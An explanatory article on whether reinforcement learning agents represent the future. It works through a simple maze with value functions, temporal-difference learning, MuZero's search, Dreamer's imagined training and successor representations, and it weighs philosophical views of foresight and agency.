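# Do reinforcement learning agents represent the future? Foresight in learned systems

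## How a reinforcement learning agent carries information about the future

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. The system is called the agent, the score is the reward, and whatever the agent interacts with is its environment. Engineers use the method for programs that play games, control robot arms and plan routes for autonomous vehicles, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. An agent that chose actions only for the next reward would do badly at most of these tasks, because good choices depend on what comes later. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether an agent that has learned to choose well thereby represents the future or has only picked up habits that happen to suit its surroundings.

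A small simulated agent is at a fork in a maze. Food lies two steps away on the left, and water, which earns the agent less reward, lies two steps away on the right. The agent has run the maze many times and now always turns left. It has not reached the food on this run, and it never will if the experimenter removed the food overnight, so something already inside the agent must produce the turn. The question is how this internal cause relates to the food. The same turn could come from a rule to go left at the fork, a higher stored value for left than for right, or a stored map of where each turn leads.

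Foresight is, at minimum, acting on information about outcomes that have not yet happened. What else it requires is disputed. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and plays its role in the system by standing for it. Its content is what it is about and what it presents as being the case. For example, a thermometer reading of 30 degrees is about the room's temperature, and it is wrong if the room is at 20.

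### States, rewards and values

At each moment the agent is in some state, meaning its situation as far as it has information about it. It picks an action, then receives a reward from the environment and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions, sometimes by giving each action a probability, such as going left nine times in ten. Learning changes the policy so that total reward over time goes up.

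Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, warn against reading these technical terms in their everyday sense. An "agent" is a formal entity and need not be a whole organism. The "environment" is the set of states written into the problem, which need not correspond to anything physical. The warning applies to the maze, where the "food" is so far only a state with a reward attached.

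Most reinforcement learning methods count a later reward for less than an early one. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0 the agent cares only about the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes more farsighted. The value of a state is then the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to its policy:

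V(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ is the reward on the step after that, and E is the average over any randomness. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of this quantity. It can also take an action as input, and Q(s, a) is then the expected total after taking action a in state s.

An action's reward often differs from its value. The philosopher Haas gives the example of making coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not. Grinding still has a high value because it leads to the coffee. An agent with good value estimates can therefore behave sensibly even though most states give no reward.

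Now the maze can have numbers. Call the fork S. From S, the action Left leads to a place A, and the only way on from A leads to C, where the food is worth 10. Right leads to B and then on to D, where the water is worth 6. Reward comes on arrival, the other steps pay nothing, and the run ends at C or D. With a discount of 0.9:

Q(S, Left) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(S, Right) = 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

So the agent should go left. The discount would matter if the water were one step away, at B. At a discount of 0.9, the food would be worth 9 and the water 6, so the agent should still go left, but at 0.5 the food would be worth only 5 and the agent should go right.

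A value also carries information about the agent's own future behaviour, because it depends on what the agent will do later. If the agent at S always chooses Left, the state S is worth 9. If it flips a coin at the fork, S is worth 7.2, halfway between 9 and 5.4, even though the maze is the same.

### How the numbers get there

An agent could learn these values by waiting until each run ends and averaging the totals. Temporal-difference learning, the best-known alternative, updates its estimates during the run. Haas explains it with a weather example that goes back to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60%. The forecaster could wait until Saturday to judge Monday's forecast, but Tuesday's forecast is already a reason to revise Monday's down, and temporal-difference learning makes that correction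 immediately.

In symbols, after a step from state s to the next state s′ with reward R, the agent changes its estimate like this:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The same rule works for action values.

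Suppose the maze agent starts with every estimate at zero, uses a step size of 0.5, and goes left on each run. On the first run, the step from S to A changes no estimates, because it brings no reward and A's estimate is still zero. The step from A to C brings a reward of 10, which raises A's estimate to 5. On the second run, the agent updates the value of Left at the fork as soon as it reaches A, before it gets to the food. The update moves that value toward 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, raising it from 0 to 2.25. A's estimate then rises to 7.5. On the third run, Left rises to 4.5 and A to 8.75, and with more runs they settle at 9 and 10.

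The agent calculated each number from the number one step further along, plus any reward it received, without ever predicting that it would arrive at C. All the numbers come from past runs. The estimate of 9 at the fork results from food the agent has already eaten, so it is reliable for the next run only as long as the maze stays the same.

However, the estimate is more than a record, because it is defined in terms of rewards still to come and the learning rule corrects it using what happens afterwards. In a clear sense, then, it can turn out too high or too low. Something like this error also occurs in brains. According to Haas, work in the mid-1990s found that the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals closely follows the temporal-difference rule, with the neurons responding when things go better or worse than expected. This finding made it natural for neuroscientists to speak of brains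 "representing value", but it leaves open whether representing value amounts to representing the future.

### What a value table stores and what a model stores

Some agents learn a world model, either in addition to values or instead of them. A world model predicts what follows from a state and an action. In a maze this small, both the values and the model fit in a table with four rows.

| Situation and action | Value table | Transition model |
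|---|---|---|
| At S, Left | 9 | next state A, reward 0 |
| At S, Right | 5.4 | next state B, reward 0 |
| At A, onward | 10 | next state C, reward 10 |
| At B, onward | 6 | next state D, reward 6 |

The row for Left at the fork shows the difference best. In the value table it holds the number 9, which is all the agent needs in order to choose. But many different futures are worth 9. There could be a reward of 9 on the very next step, or a reward of 10 one step later, or an even chance of 20 or nothing one step later. The value table cannot tell these apart. It contains no C, no order of events and no delay, because the learning rule has folded them all into one figure. (A policy stored on its own contains less still. It holds "at S, go Left" and gives no indication of how much better Left is.)

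The transition model has the opposite gap. It contains C and the fact that A comes before C, but not the 9. To find that Left is the better turn, the agent has to chain two rows together, discount the 10 at the end, do the same for Right, and compare. The two agents make identical choices as long as nothing changes, so psychologists rely on revaluation tests, which change how much an outcome is worth after training.

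Neither table contains food as such. Rusanen and colleagues make this point about rewards in general. A capuchin monkey in an experiment may work for a piece of grapefruit, but on their account the reward is not the grapefruit or the glucose in it. Sugar is rewarding for a capuchin but not for a cat, and more rewarding for a hungry animal than for a full one. So they hold that the question of whether a reward signal is "really" about glucose or grapefruit does not arise.

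Rusanen and colleagues nevertheless argue that value estimates and forward models (their term for world models) are both representations. Value estimates stand in for the reward the agent can expect to accumulate, and a forward model stands in for states the environment might enter if the agent acted in a certain way. Those states do not exist yet and may never exist, so they could not have triggered the representation the way a passing fly triggers a cell in a frog's eye. This argument is aimed at enactivists, philosophers such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that a creature can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. Rusanen and colleagues think the enactivists have treated sensory detection as the pattern for all representation, and that reinforcement learning provides a different pattern, in which success is measured by reward rather than accuracy.

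This is a good argument against the idea that a representation needs a present cause, but it does less to show that the maze agent's 9 is a representation at all. Mathematicians define "value" as expected future reward, and an enactivist can accept that definition and still say that the number in the machine only steers the agent left. Rusanen and colleagues also note that although the forward model stands in for the formal environment, and the formal environment may stand in for the real one, it does not follow that the model stands in for the real one. This matters a good deal for a robot that fetches actual objects, but hardly at all in a simulated maze, where the food exists only in the formal environment.

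### Planning before acting, and planning during training

Engineers call an agent model-free if they build and train it without an explicit world model, and model-based if it learns or is given one and uses it to choose actions or to train its policy. Haas connects this distinction to the one between habit-based and goal-directed decisions in the study of animal learning. Habit-based decisions rely on values learned earlier, as when an animal presses a button because pressing it brought a reward before. Goal-directed decisions involve searching ahead through possible actions and their outcomes, as when a chess player considers three moves and the replies to each. McGill University lecture slides titled *Model-Based RL* pair value functions with intuition, policies with reflexes and habits, and the model with "thinking". The pairing is useful for teaching, but critics of machine foresight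 doubt that running a model counts as thinking.

An agent can have a model without using it to choose an action. In decision-time planning, the agent predicts and compares the consequences of its possible actions just before choosing one. At S, the maze agent would run its model along Left to A and then C, and along Right to B and then D, get values of 9 and 5.4, and go left. A sequence of predicted states that an agent produces by applying its model repeatedly is called a rollout, so here the agent compares two rollouts of two steps each. If it already has accurate values for A and B (10 and 6), it needs to predict only one step and can use those values instead of predicting further. Rusanen and colleagues note that one step of prediction is enough for the best choice when the value estimates are perfect. Learned estimates seldom are, so predicting more steps can improve the choice.

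Training-time planning puts the same model to use earlier. The agent improves its policy or its values on simulated experience, and later it acts without looking ahead. Sutton and Barto (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give a very plain version called Q-planning, whose rollouts are only one step long. The procedure picks a state and an action at random, asks the model for a next state and a reward, and then updates the stored value as if the step had really happened:

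Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term with "max" takes the value of the best action available in the predicted next state. In the maze, the procedure might draw "at S, Left". The model returns A with a reward of 0, and the value of Left moves toward 0.9 times the value of the best action at A. After enough draws the table holds 9 and 5.4 again, and this can happen without the agent taking any real steps after it learned the model.

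After training, this agent has the same four numbers as an agent that never had a model, and at the fork it picks the larger one in the same way. Its values came from predictions about A and C, but it makes no prediction about either when it turns. Anyone who says that model-based agents have foresight therefore has to specify whether they mean the agent at the fork or the process that trained it. The two best-known families of large model-based agents differ in this respect. MuZero searches ahead before each move, while Dreamer trains a policy inside its model's rollouts.

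Agents of that size have no table to inspect. A neural network compresses camera images or a game screen into a latent state, an internal vector of numbers that encodes the agent's situation. The world model takes the current latent state and a hypothetical action and returns the next latent state, along with predictions such as the expected reward. Repeating the step gives a rollout in latent space. Rusanen and colleagues point out that in one type of system, the type MuZero belongs to, training only requires the latent state to help the system predict what matters for reward. The latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the original image, or match the true state of the environment. A rollout through the maze might thus be a string of vectors that yields the right value for Left, with no part that an outsider could identify as "C".

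The label "model-free" is also hard to interpret. It describes what the engineers built, but a large network may learn structure that nobody designed. A network with only a policy and a value estimate could, in principle, have learned something that works like a model because it helped to earn reward, and the architecture diagram can't show whether this has happened.

### Reading an agent's internal states, and changing them

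One of the two main tools researchers use to find out what such a network contains is a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a variable off the network's internal activations. Suppose the maze agent is a neural network, and the experimenter swaps the food and the water between C and D from run to run, with a coloured light at the fork that indicates which is where. The experimenter records the activations at the fork over many runs, trains a probe to predict from them whether the agent will end up at C or D, and tests it on new runs. If the probe does much better than chance, the activations at the fork contain information about the agent's destination. But the light already reveals the destination, so the probe may be detecting only the light's colour rather than anything the network has worked out about where it is going. Experimenters can guard against this by training the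 same probe on the raw input, or on a network that has not learned the task, and checking how much better it does on the trained network. Even if it does better, the agent may not use the information the probe finds.

An intervention tests whether the agent uses the information a probe finds. The researcher deliberately changes internal activations to see whether behaviour changes accordingly. In the maze, the researcher would leave the light alone and shift the activations at the fork until the probe reads "D" instead of "C". If the agent then turns right, those activations helped determine its choice. If it still turns left, the probe had found information the agent wasn't using to choose. A positive result still needs careful interpretation, since the change may have caused the turn directly, without altering any estimate of what lies at the end of it. A better test would look for several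 simultaneous effects that only make sense together, such as a right turn along with a drop in predicted reward from 9 to 5.4 when the food has stayed on the left.

### Four views of the same agent

Nobody in this debate disputes the arithmetic of the maze. The disagreement is over how to describe an agent that gets it right, and there are four main positions:

- An agent has foresight when it uses a world model to simulate what its possible actions would lead to, and the results determine what it does.
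- Simulation is unnecessary, because a learned prediction that guides action already carries information about the future, whether it is a value function or a successor representation (a learned table of how often, discounted by delay, the agent can expect each state to follow the present one).
- Associative learning, the strengthening of links between stimuli, responses and rewards, can produce a great deal of behaviour that looks planned, so planned-looking behaviour is weak evidence of foresight.
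- Foresight requires thinking about the future as the future, as people do in mental time travel when they imagine an episode of their own lives that is still to come, and predicting the next state is not enough for that.

Some of these positions are compatible. The associative position is mostly a claim about what explains behaviour, and someone who holds it could agree that an agent that actually runs simulations has foresight. The position about time sets a higher standard than the others, and its defenders can accept everything the engineers say about rollouts but deny that a rollout meets that standard.

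The disagreements centre on four questions. The first is what would make the 9 at the fork, or the C in a rollout, about food still to come, when everything that produced it lies in the past. The second is whether the agent acts on such a state or merely contains it, which interventions can help test. The third is which behaviour could distinguish a creature that looks ahead from one with well-tuned habits. Researchers working with apes, ravens, jays and rats faced this problem long before anyone studied it in machines. The fourth is whether the agent intends to reach the food, which passing every such test would not settle.

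## The view that simulating outcomes is foresight

Suppose the maze agent runs its model at the fork, predicts food at the end of one branch and water at the end of the other, and turns left as a result. On the first of the four views, this is foresight. The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement of this view in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. The organism could then try out several alternatives, choose the best, and react to a situation before it arose.

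Craik broke such thinking into three steps. The thinker translates outside events into internal symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into the world, by acting on it or by checking it against what happens. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand before building it goes through all three. Craik didn't require a model to look like the thing it modelled. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers whose parts work together in much the way the components of a tide do, so an operator can use it to predict tides.

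The model-based maze agent fits this description. It has symbols for A and C and rules that lead from one to the next, and it chooses its turn by the outcome they predict. If the model had predicted food on the right, the agent would have turned right. The prediction can also be wrong about something specific. If the experimenter removed the food overnight, the agent would wrongly predict food at C, whereas a stored value of 9 would be wrong only about an amount.

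### Acting for reasons

The philosopher Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, connects this kind of agent to the philosophy of action. His topic is forward search, a form of decision-time planning. He claims that artificial agents that search in this way are capable of something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. With its middle steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

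1. Reinforcement learning systems are agents in a minimal sense.
2. An agent acts for a reason when some consideration favours an action and the agent does it because it is sensitive to how that consideration bears on the action.
3. That an action would lead to a good outcome is a consideration in its favour.
4. An agent that uses forward search derives the outcomes of its possible actions from a model, evaluates them and acts on the result, so it is sensitive to that consideration in the required way.
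5. Such an agent is therefore capable of acting for reasons.

The opening premise and the conclusion are Butlin's claims, and the steps between are a reconstruction of what would connect them.

Butlin defends the premise about minimal agency at more length in *Machine learning, functions and goals*. He compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which trains image classifiers and spam filters on labelled examples. Both kinds of system learn to give different outputs for different inputs, which is enough to meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. Butlin thinks these criteria are too broad. Only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's later benefits, so only it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their next inputs. For example, the maze agent gets to A by turning left, whereas a spam filter's classification of one email does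 not help bring about the next email.

The second premise is more open to objection. Many philosophers think that acting for a reason takes more than sensitivity to outcomes. They think the agent must also be able to recognise the consideration as a reason and ask whether it is a good one. The maze agent can't do this, because the reward function determines what counts as good and the agent has no way to question the score. Butlin's wording allows for this objection, since he claims only a form of agency that deserves the name, not the full human kind.

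Even so, an agent that searches differs from one with only a value table. Both turn left, but only the searching agent can derive from its model that Left leads to food, and it acts on the result. This meets the minimal definition of foresight, but it is not intention if, as the philosopher Michael Bratman holds, intending involves commitment to a plan.

### How MuZero searches before each move

MuZero is the best-known large agent that works this way. DeepMind researchers introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Classical game programs search using the game's rules, but MuZero, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, searches using an abstract model it has learned. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in terms of three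 learned functions.

An encoder h turns the observations so far into a latent state:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

A dynamics function g serves as the world model, and MuZero applies it repeatedly to produce a rollout of predicted rewards r and latent states s:

r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, a⁰), then r², s² = g(s¹, a¹), and so on

A prediction function f returns a policy π and a value estimate v for any latent state:

π, v = f(s)

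Before each move, MuZero uses these functions to grow a tree of possible futures from the current state. On each pass it walks down the tree, at every point taking the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × π(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

Q(a) is the average return from earlier passes that took action a, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and c stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. The second term favours actions that have high probability under the policy and that the search has tried less often. When a pass reaches an untried action, MuZero runs the dynamics function once, adds the new state to the tree, and uses the predicted rewards and value to update the averages along the path back to the root.

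Suppose MuZero is at the fork early in training. It predicts rewards correctly, and its value estimate of 6 for B is correct, but its estimate for A is 4 when it should be 10. A pass to the left returns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and a pass to the right returns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so one step of lookahead favours right. As the search makes more passes to the right, the bonus for left grows until a pass goes left again. This pass continues to C, where the dynamics function predicts a reward of 10, so the pass returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average for left is now 6.3, which is higher than 5.4, and further passes raise it. When the search ends, MuZero samples a move, giving more probability to the actions it visited more often, so with enough passes it will usually turn left.

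In this case, the search corrected a mistake the agent would have made by relying on its stored values. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this ability to recover from errors in the policy or model as an advantage of search, and describes search as real-time deliberation instead of pre-computation.

Two features of MuZero complicate the view that simulating outcomes is foresight. Its latent states need only help it predict rewards, values and policies, so it is an open question what they represent. MuZero also trains π on the results of its searches, so its lookahead constantly changes which actions π favors before any search.

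### How Dreamer trains inside its model

The Dreamer agents, developed by the computer scientist Danijar Hafner and colleagues, run their rollouts at a different time. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out how the third version, DreamerV3, works. Its latent state has two parts. One is a running memory h, which a recurrent network (a network that feeds its own last state back in) updates at each step:

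hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The other part, z, is a compressed code for the current image, which an encoder computes from the image and h. A separate predictor predicts z from h alone, before the image arrives, and training moves the prediction and the code closer together. Once the predictions are good, the model can run without images by using its prediction in place of the real code, taking an action, updating h and predicting the next code. Other parts of the network predict the reward at each step and whether the episode continues.

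Dreamer then learns its behaviour from these rollouts, which its developers call imagined trajectories. It starts from states in its recorded experience and runs the model 15 steps forward, choosing actions with its current policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state, including rewards beyond the 15 steps. Training makes actions more likely if their returns exceed the critic's estimate and less likely if they fall short. When the agent plays, it encodes what it sees and the policy picks an action without a rollout.

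Dreamer also compares futures less directly than MuZero does. According to *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026), Dreamer samples a single latent state at each point, so it follows one trajectory instead of tracking several possible futures at once. Craik's organism tries out alternatives and concludes which is best, while Dreamer reaches the equivalent of that conclusion gradually, through many small adjustments to its policy.

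*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data or a hand-designed curriculum. To mine a diamond, a player first has to gather materials and craft a chain of tools. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap gave a harder form of the task to Dreamer 4, the newest version Hafner lists on his website. It had to learn entirely from recordings, without playing the game during training.

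They trained Dreamer 4 in three phases. It first learned a world model from 2,541 hours of video of human players with their mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining particular items. In the last phase it improved its policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts inside the world model. The target for its value estimates combines predicted rewards with later estimates:

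Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and λ sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout instead of the value estimate. The policy update uses the sign of the difference between the return and the value estimate but ignores its size. Another term keeps the policy close to the imitated human behaviour.

Across 1,000 hour-long test episodes in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and reached a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that Hafner and colleagues built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better and worked faster than the same agent stopped before the last training phase, practice inside the model, and the gains were larger for harder items. That practice therefore taught the agent something that imitation hadn't.

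The researchers supplied the long-range plan, though, by guiding Dreamer 4 to the diamond with a fixed sequence of task prompts. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get one. Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997 halves a reward's weight about every 231 actions, or roughly 12 seconds of play, so whatever foresight it has covers the next part of a task.

### Foresight or rehearsed habit

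A trained Dreamer agent turns left at the fork without first simulating the food. It did simulate outcomes during training, so whether the turn is foresight depends on whether that earlier simulation counts.

There is a good case that Dreamer's trained response shows foresight, even if it doesn't simulate outcomes when it acts. A driver who has mentally rehearsed what to do in a skid steers correctly at once, without deliberating, and most people would credit her with foresight. Dreamer likewise responds as it does because of where its model predicted that response would lead. Dreamer 4 had never received a reward in the real game, so its response isn't an ordinary habit formed by past rewards. The outcomes that shaped the last phase of its training had happened only in the model.

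Räz (2016) offers some support in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. He argues that an agent must control its actions, and that it can gain this control, or come to own the mechanism behind its actions, only by learning. If he is right, Dreamer's training is more than background to the turn. But his notion of agency is thin and explicitly includes behaviour that reasons don't guide. His argument supports calling the turn the agent's own, but leaves open whether the agent has any view of where the turn leads.

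The case for calling it habit starts from what the agent does when it chooses. Räz works with projective simulation, a model that the physicist Hans Briegel helped to introduce in 2012, and quotes a passage from its originators that fits Dreamer closely. They describe simple agents in which learning shapes a circuit that then runs as a reflex. They suggest that more complex behaviour needs an agent that can call up memories without immediately moving, and so can "think for a while" before it decides. Dreamer calls up possible situations without moving, but only in training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which looks for planning in networks that have no explicit world model, deliberately excludes planning during training from its definition.

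The objection is stronger if the maze changes after training and the agent's world model is updated so that it correctly predicts that C is empty. A searching agent will turn right on its next run, but a Dreamer agent will probably keep turning left until further rehearsal changes its policy, despite its accurate prediction about C. Hamrick and colleagues note more generally that training-time planners tend to be as brittle as model-free agents when test conditions differ from training.

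A defender can answer that this is still foresight, but out of date. People also act on old plans when they haven't heard that something has changed. But the Dreamer agent's model has already been updated, and the update doesn't affect the turn. It seems more accurate to say that the training process looks ahead and produces the turn. The driver differs from Dreamer because she can usually still say what the steering is for, and stop steering that way if she notices that the road is dry.

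Dreamer 4 probably still has some information about the future when it chooses an action. In its second training phase, it learned to predict actions and rewards up to eight steps ahead from a single internal state, and Hafner and colleagues froze that part of the network before the last phase. But these predictions don't involve simulating outcomes, so a defender of the simulation view who relies on them has adopted a different view of foresight.

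Burchi and colleagues have also built Dreamer-type agents in which rehearsal is hard to separate from decision, because the agents keep training during the test. At the start of each episode, the agent copies its trained networks. At every step it updates the copy, drawing half of its data from the current episode and half from its earlier training. It revises its world model, practises in the revised model, and then makes its next move.

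The method made a large difference in mazes where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to remember where coloured targets are. In the largest two-dimensional maze, DreamerV3's average score rose from 46.2 to 185.0. A human player averaged 201.0, and taking the shortest path every time would have earned 311.4. In the smallest maze, where DreamerV3 already did well, its score rose only from 121.2 to 122.1. Test-time training also made the world model's predictions more accurate, so some of the gain may come from better memory of the maze and not from fresh rehearsal, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

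An agent like this would stop going to an empty C much sooner than an ordinary Dreamer agent. But its rehearsal still starts from sampled past situations and affects the next move only by changing the policy. Someone who thinks foresight requires comparing the options in front of the agent will still deny that this agent has foresight. There is much less reason to deny it if foresight requires only that new information about outcomes reaches the action in time.

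### How much search adds at the moment of choice

MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to produce the targets its policy learns from, and to choose moves when it is tested. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses by building versions of MuZero that lacked some of them. They ran the versions on eight tasks and scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

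An agent that used the model only one step deep in training, and never searched to choose a move, had a median score of 46.7. Adding deep search only for the learning targets raised the score to 68.5, and adding it only for choosing moves in training raised it to 66.7. Adding both raised it to 90.3, even though this agent used only its trained policy to choose moves at test time. Searching at test time as well added another 9.7 points, bringing the score to 100. In a separate comparison on seven of the tasks, turning on search at test time for agents trained as full MuZero added 7.4 percentage points.

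The medians hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Score without search at test | Full MuZero | Normalised score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | 202.7 | 620.1 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go (share of games won) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (stand up) | 692.1 | 788.0 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban (share of puzzles solved) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 41,960 | 45,347 | 92.5 |
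| Cheetah (run) | 839.6 | 885.6 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 300.3 | 310.1 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 29,970 | 29,917 | 100.3 |

The trained policy solved 85% of Sokoban puzzles without looking ahead, even though Sokoban seems to demand planning because a wrong push of a box can be irreversible. Performance without lookahead fell far more in Go, and also in Acrobot, which doesn't seem to require thinking. The task alone was therefore a poor guide to where the agent needed to simulate.

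More search didn't reliably help either. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 passes per move, the median result fell 4.7 points below the ordinary agent's, possibly because small errors in the model add up over long rollouts. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator gained only about 2 points. When they replaced MuZero's search with one that ignored the policy and tried every action in turn, performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. The new search often reached actions that the policy would rarely take, and the value estimates for those actions were unreliable.

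This last result makes it hard to separate foresight neatly from habit. MuZero's lookahead works because trained habits guide it to the futures worth examining. Human chess players probably rely on habit in the same way, so MuZero's search can still count as foresight, but it can't take over wherever the habits fail. Flexibility in new situations is supposed to be the main benefit of a model, and here the gains were small. In unfamiliar Minipacman mazes, search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 passes and hurt performance beyond that. Hamrick and colleagues point out that they studied single tasks, most of them deterministic and fully visible, so their results may understate how much search helps elsewhere.

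Work from 2026 on other kinds of agent has mixed results and doesn't change the MuZero figures. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested systems that predict a sequence of actions together with images of the result. Picking at random among 16 candidate sequences succeeded 50.2% of the time, and picking the one with the highest learned value succeeded 51.6%, a difference well within chance. Perfect selection would have reached 59.4%, so better options were available but the agent failed to identify them. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that simulation adds little for agents that already have a tutorial to follow. In contrast, *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trained a single model to propose actions, generate images of their outcomes and revise its plans before acting. The ability carried over to unfamiliar settings, and training the model to compare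 imagined futures helped further.

None of this counts against the claim that an agent foresees when it acts on simulated outcomes, because that claim is about what produces an action, not how well the agent scores. But it is a reason not to infer from an agent's skill that it simulates outcomes. MuZero plays nearly as well on most of these tasks with its search switched off, and someone watching it play Hero couldn't tell from the score whether it was looking ahead.

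## The view that learned prediction is enough without simulation

An agent could also anticipate the food without simulating the route to it. Suppose the maze agent reaches the fork and turns left because of a learned estimate of where each turn leads. On the view that learned prediction is enough, this is foresight, because the agent is acting on information about an outcome that hasn't happened yet. It doesn't matter whether the agent worked that information out a moment ago or learned it last week. People seem to anticipate in this way all the time. A commuter who moves to the door before her stop doesn't have to picture the doors opening. If this view is right, the version of MuZero that solved 85% of its Sokoban puzzles without search may have had foresight.

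An ordinary value function is a weak example of such an estimate, because the 9 at the fork could stand for any future worth 9. The successor representation is a better example.

### A table of expected visits

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, a table of expected discounted visits to each state, in 1993. In a version that also takes an action as input, each entry is:

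M(s, a, x) = E[ 1(s₁ = x) + γ1(s₂ = x) + γ²1(s₃ = x) + … ]

Here s₁ is the next state after taking action a in state s, and 1(s₁ = x) equals 1 if that state is x and 0 if it isn't. The average E assumes that the agent keeps to its policy after the first action. With a discount of 0.9, the rows for the fork are:

| Situation and action | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At S, Left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
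| At S, Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

After a left turn the agent arrives at A on the next step, which counts 1, and at C one step later, which counts 0.9. To get the value of an action, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward for arriving in that state and adds up the results:

Q(S, Left) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(S, Right) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

Temporal-difference learning can fill in this table in the same way as a table of values, with a visit to x taking the place of a reward:

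M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + α [ 1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x) ]

With a step size of 0.5 and a left turn on every run, the entry for C at the fork is 0 after the first run, 0.225 after the second and 0.45 after the third. Multiplying these entries by 10 gives 0, 2.25 and 4.5, the same successive estimates as in the value table.

But the successor representation keeps information about particular places that the value table discards. Its 0.9 refers to C, and would be wrong about C if someone blocked the way there from A overnight. It also stores rewards separately from visits, so the agent can change its choice at once if the food becomes less rewarding. If the maze's layout changes, though, the predicted visits are out of date until the agent has learned the new route.

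Different futures can still produce the same entry in the table. An entry of 0.9 could mean that the agent will certainly reach C in two steps, or that it has a 90% chance of reaching C on the next step and no chance after that. The entries also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. If it flips a coin at the fork, its expected visits from S are 0.45 for C and 0.45 for D, which gives the value of 7.2 again.

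Someone who thinks foresight requires simulation can object that the 0.9 only summarises past runs, and that the agent at the fork multiplies stored numbers without deriving where the turn leads. The first objection is weak, because a learned transition model also comes from past runs. The second is stronger, because an agent with a model can combine a step it learned yesterday with one it learned today at the moment of choice, whereas an agent with a successor table needs further learning to link them. This makes the agent with a model more flexible, but it's much less clear that an agent without this ability fails to anticipate the food on a route it knows well.

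### Knowledge as a collection of predictions

Richard Sutton and colleagues generalised this idea in 2011 in a system for robots called Horde. Horde used general value functions, which can predict the total of any signal the agent can measure:

v(s) = E[ c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + … ]

The signal c replaces reward. The discount γ can vary from state to state, and setting it to 0 ends the prediction. Each general value function also has a policy, and it predicts how much of the signal there will be if the agent follows that policy. The successor representation is a set of general value functions, one for each state, whose signal is 1 when the agent arrives in that state and 0 otherwise.

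In the maze, two such predictions can distinguish the futures that the value 0.9 alone cannot. Suppose the policy is to turn left and carry on, with no discounting until the run ends. If the signal is 1 on arrival at C, the prediction at the fork is 1, which is the probability of reaching the food. If the signal is 1 on every step, the prediction is 2, which is the number of steps left in the run. An agent with both predictions has information about whether it will reach the food and when the run will end, without ever having run a model.

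Horde had many small learners running in parallel on one robot's stream of experience, each learning a different prediction. Sutton and colleagues proposed treating much of an agent's knowledge of the world as a large collection of predictions like these. One advantage is that the agent can check each prediction against what happens next, so nobody has to supply the right answers. Predictive state representations, a related idea from 2002 described in *Physical AI* (2026), go further. They describe a system entirely through predictions of future observations instead of a fixed list of hidden variables, so even the agent's description of its present situation consists of predictions.

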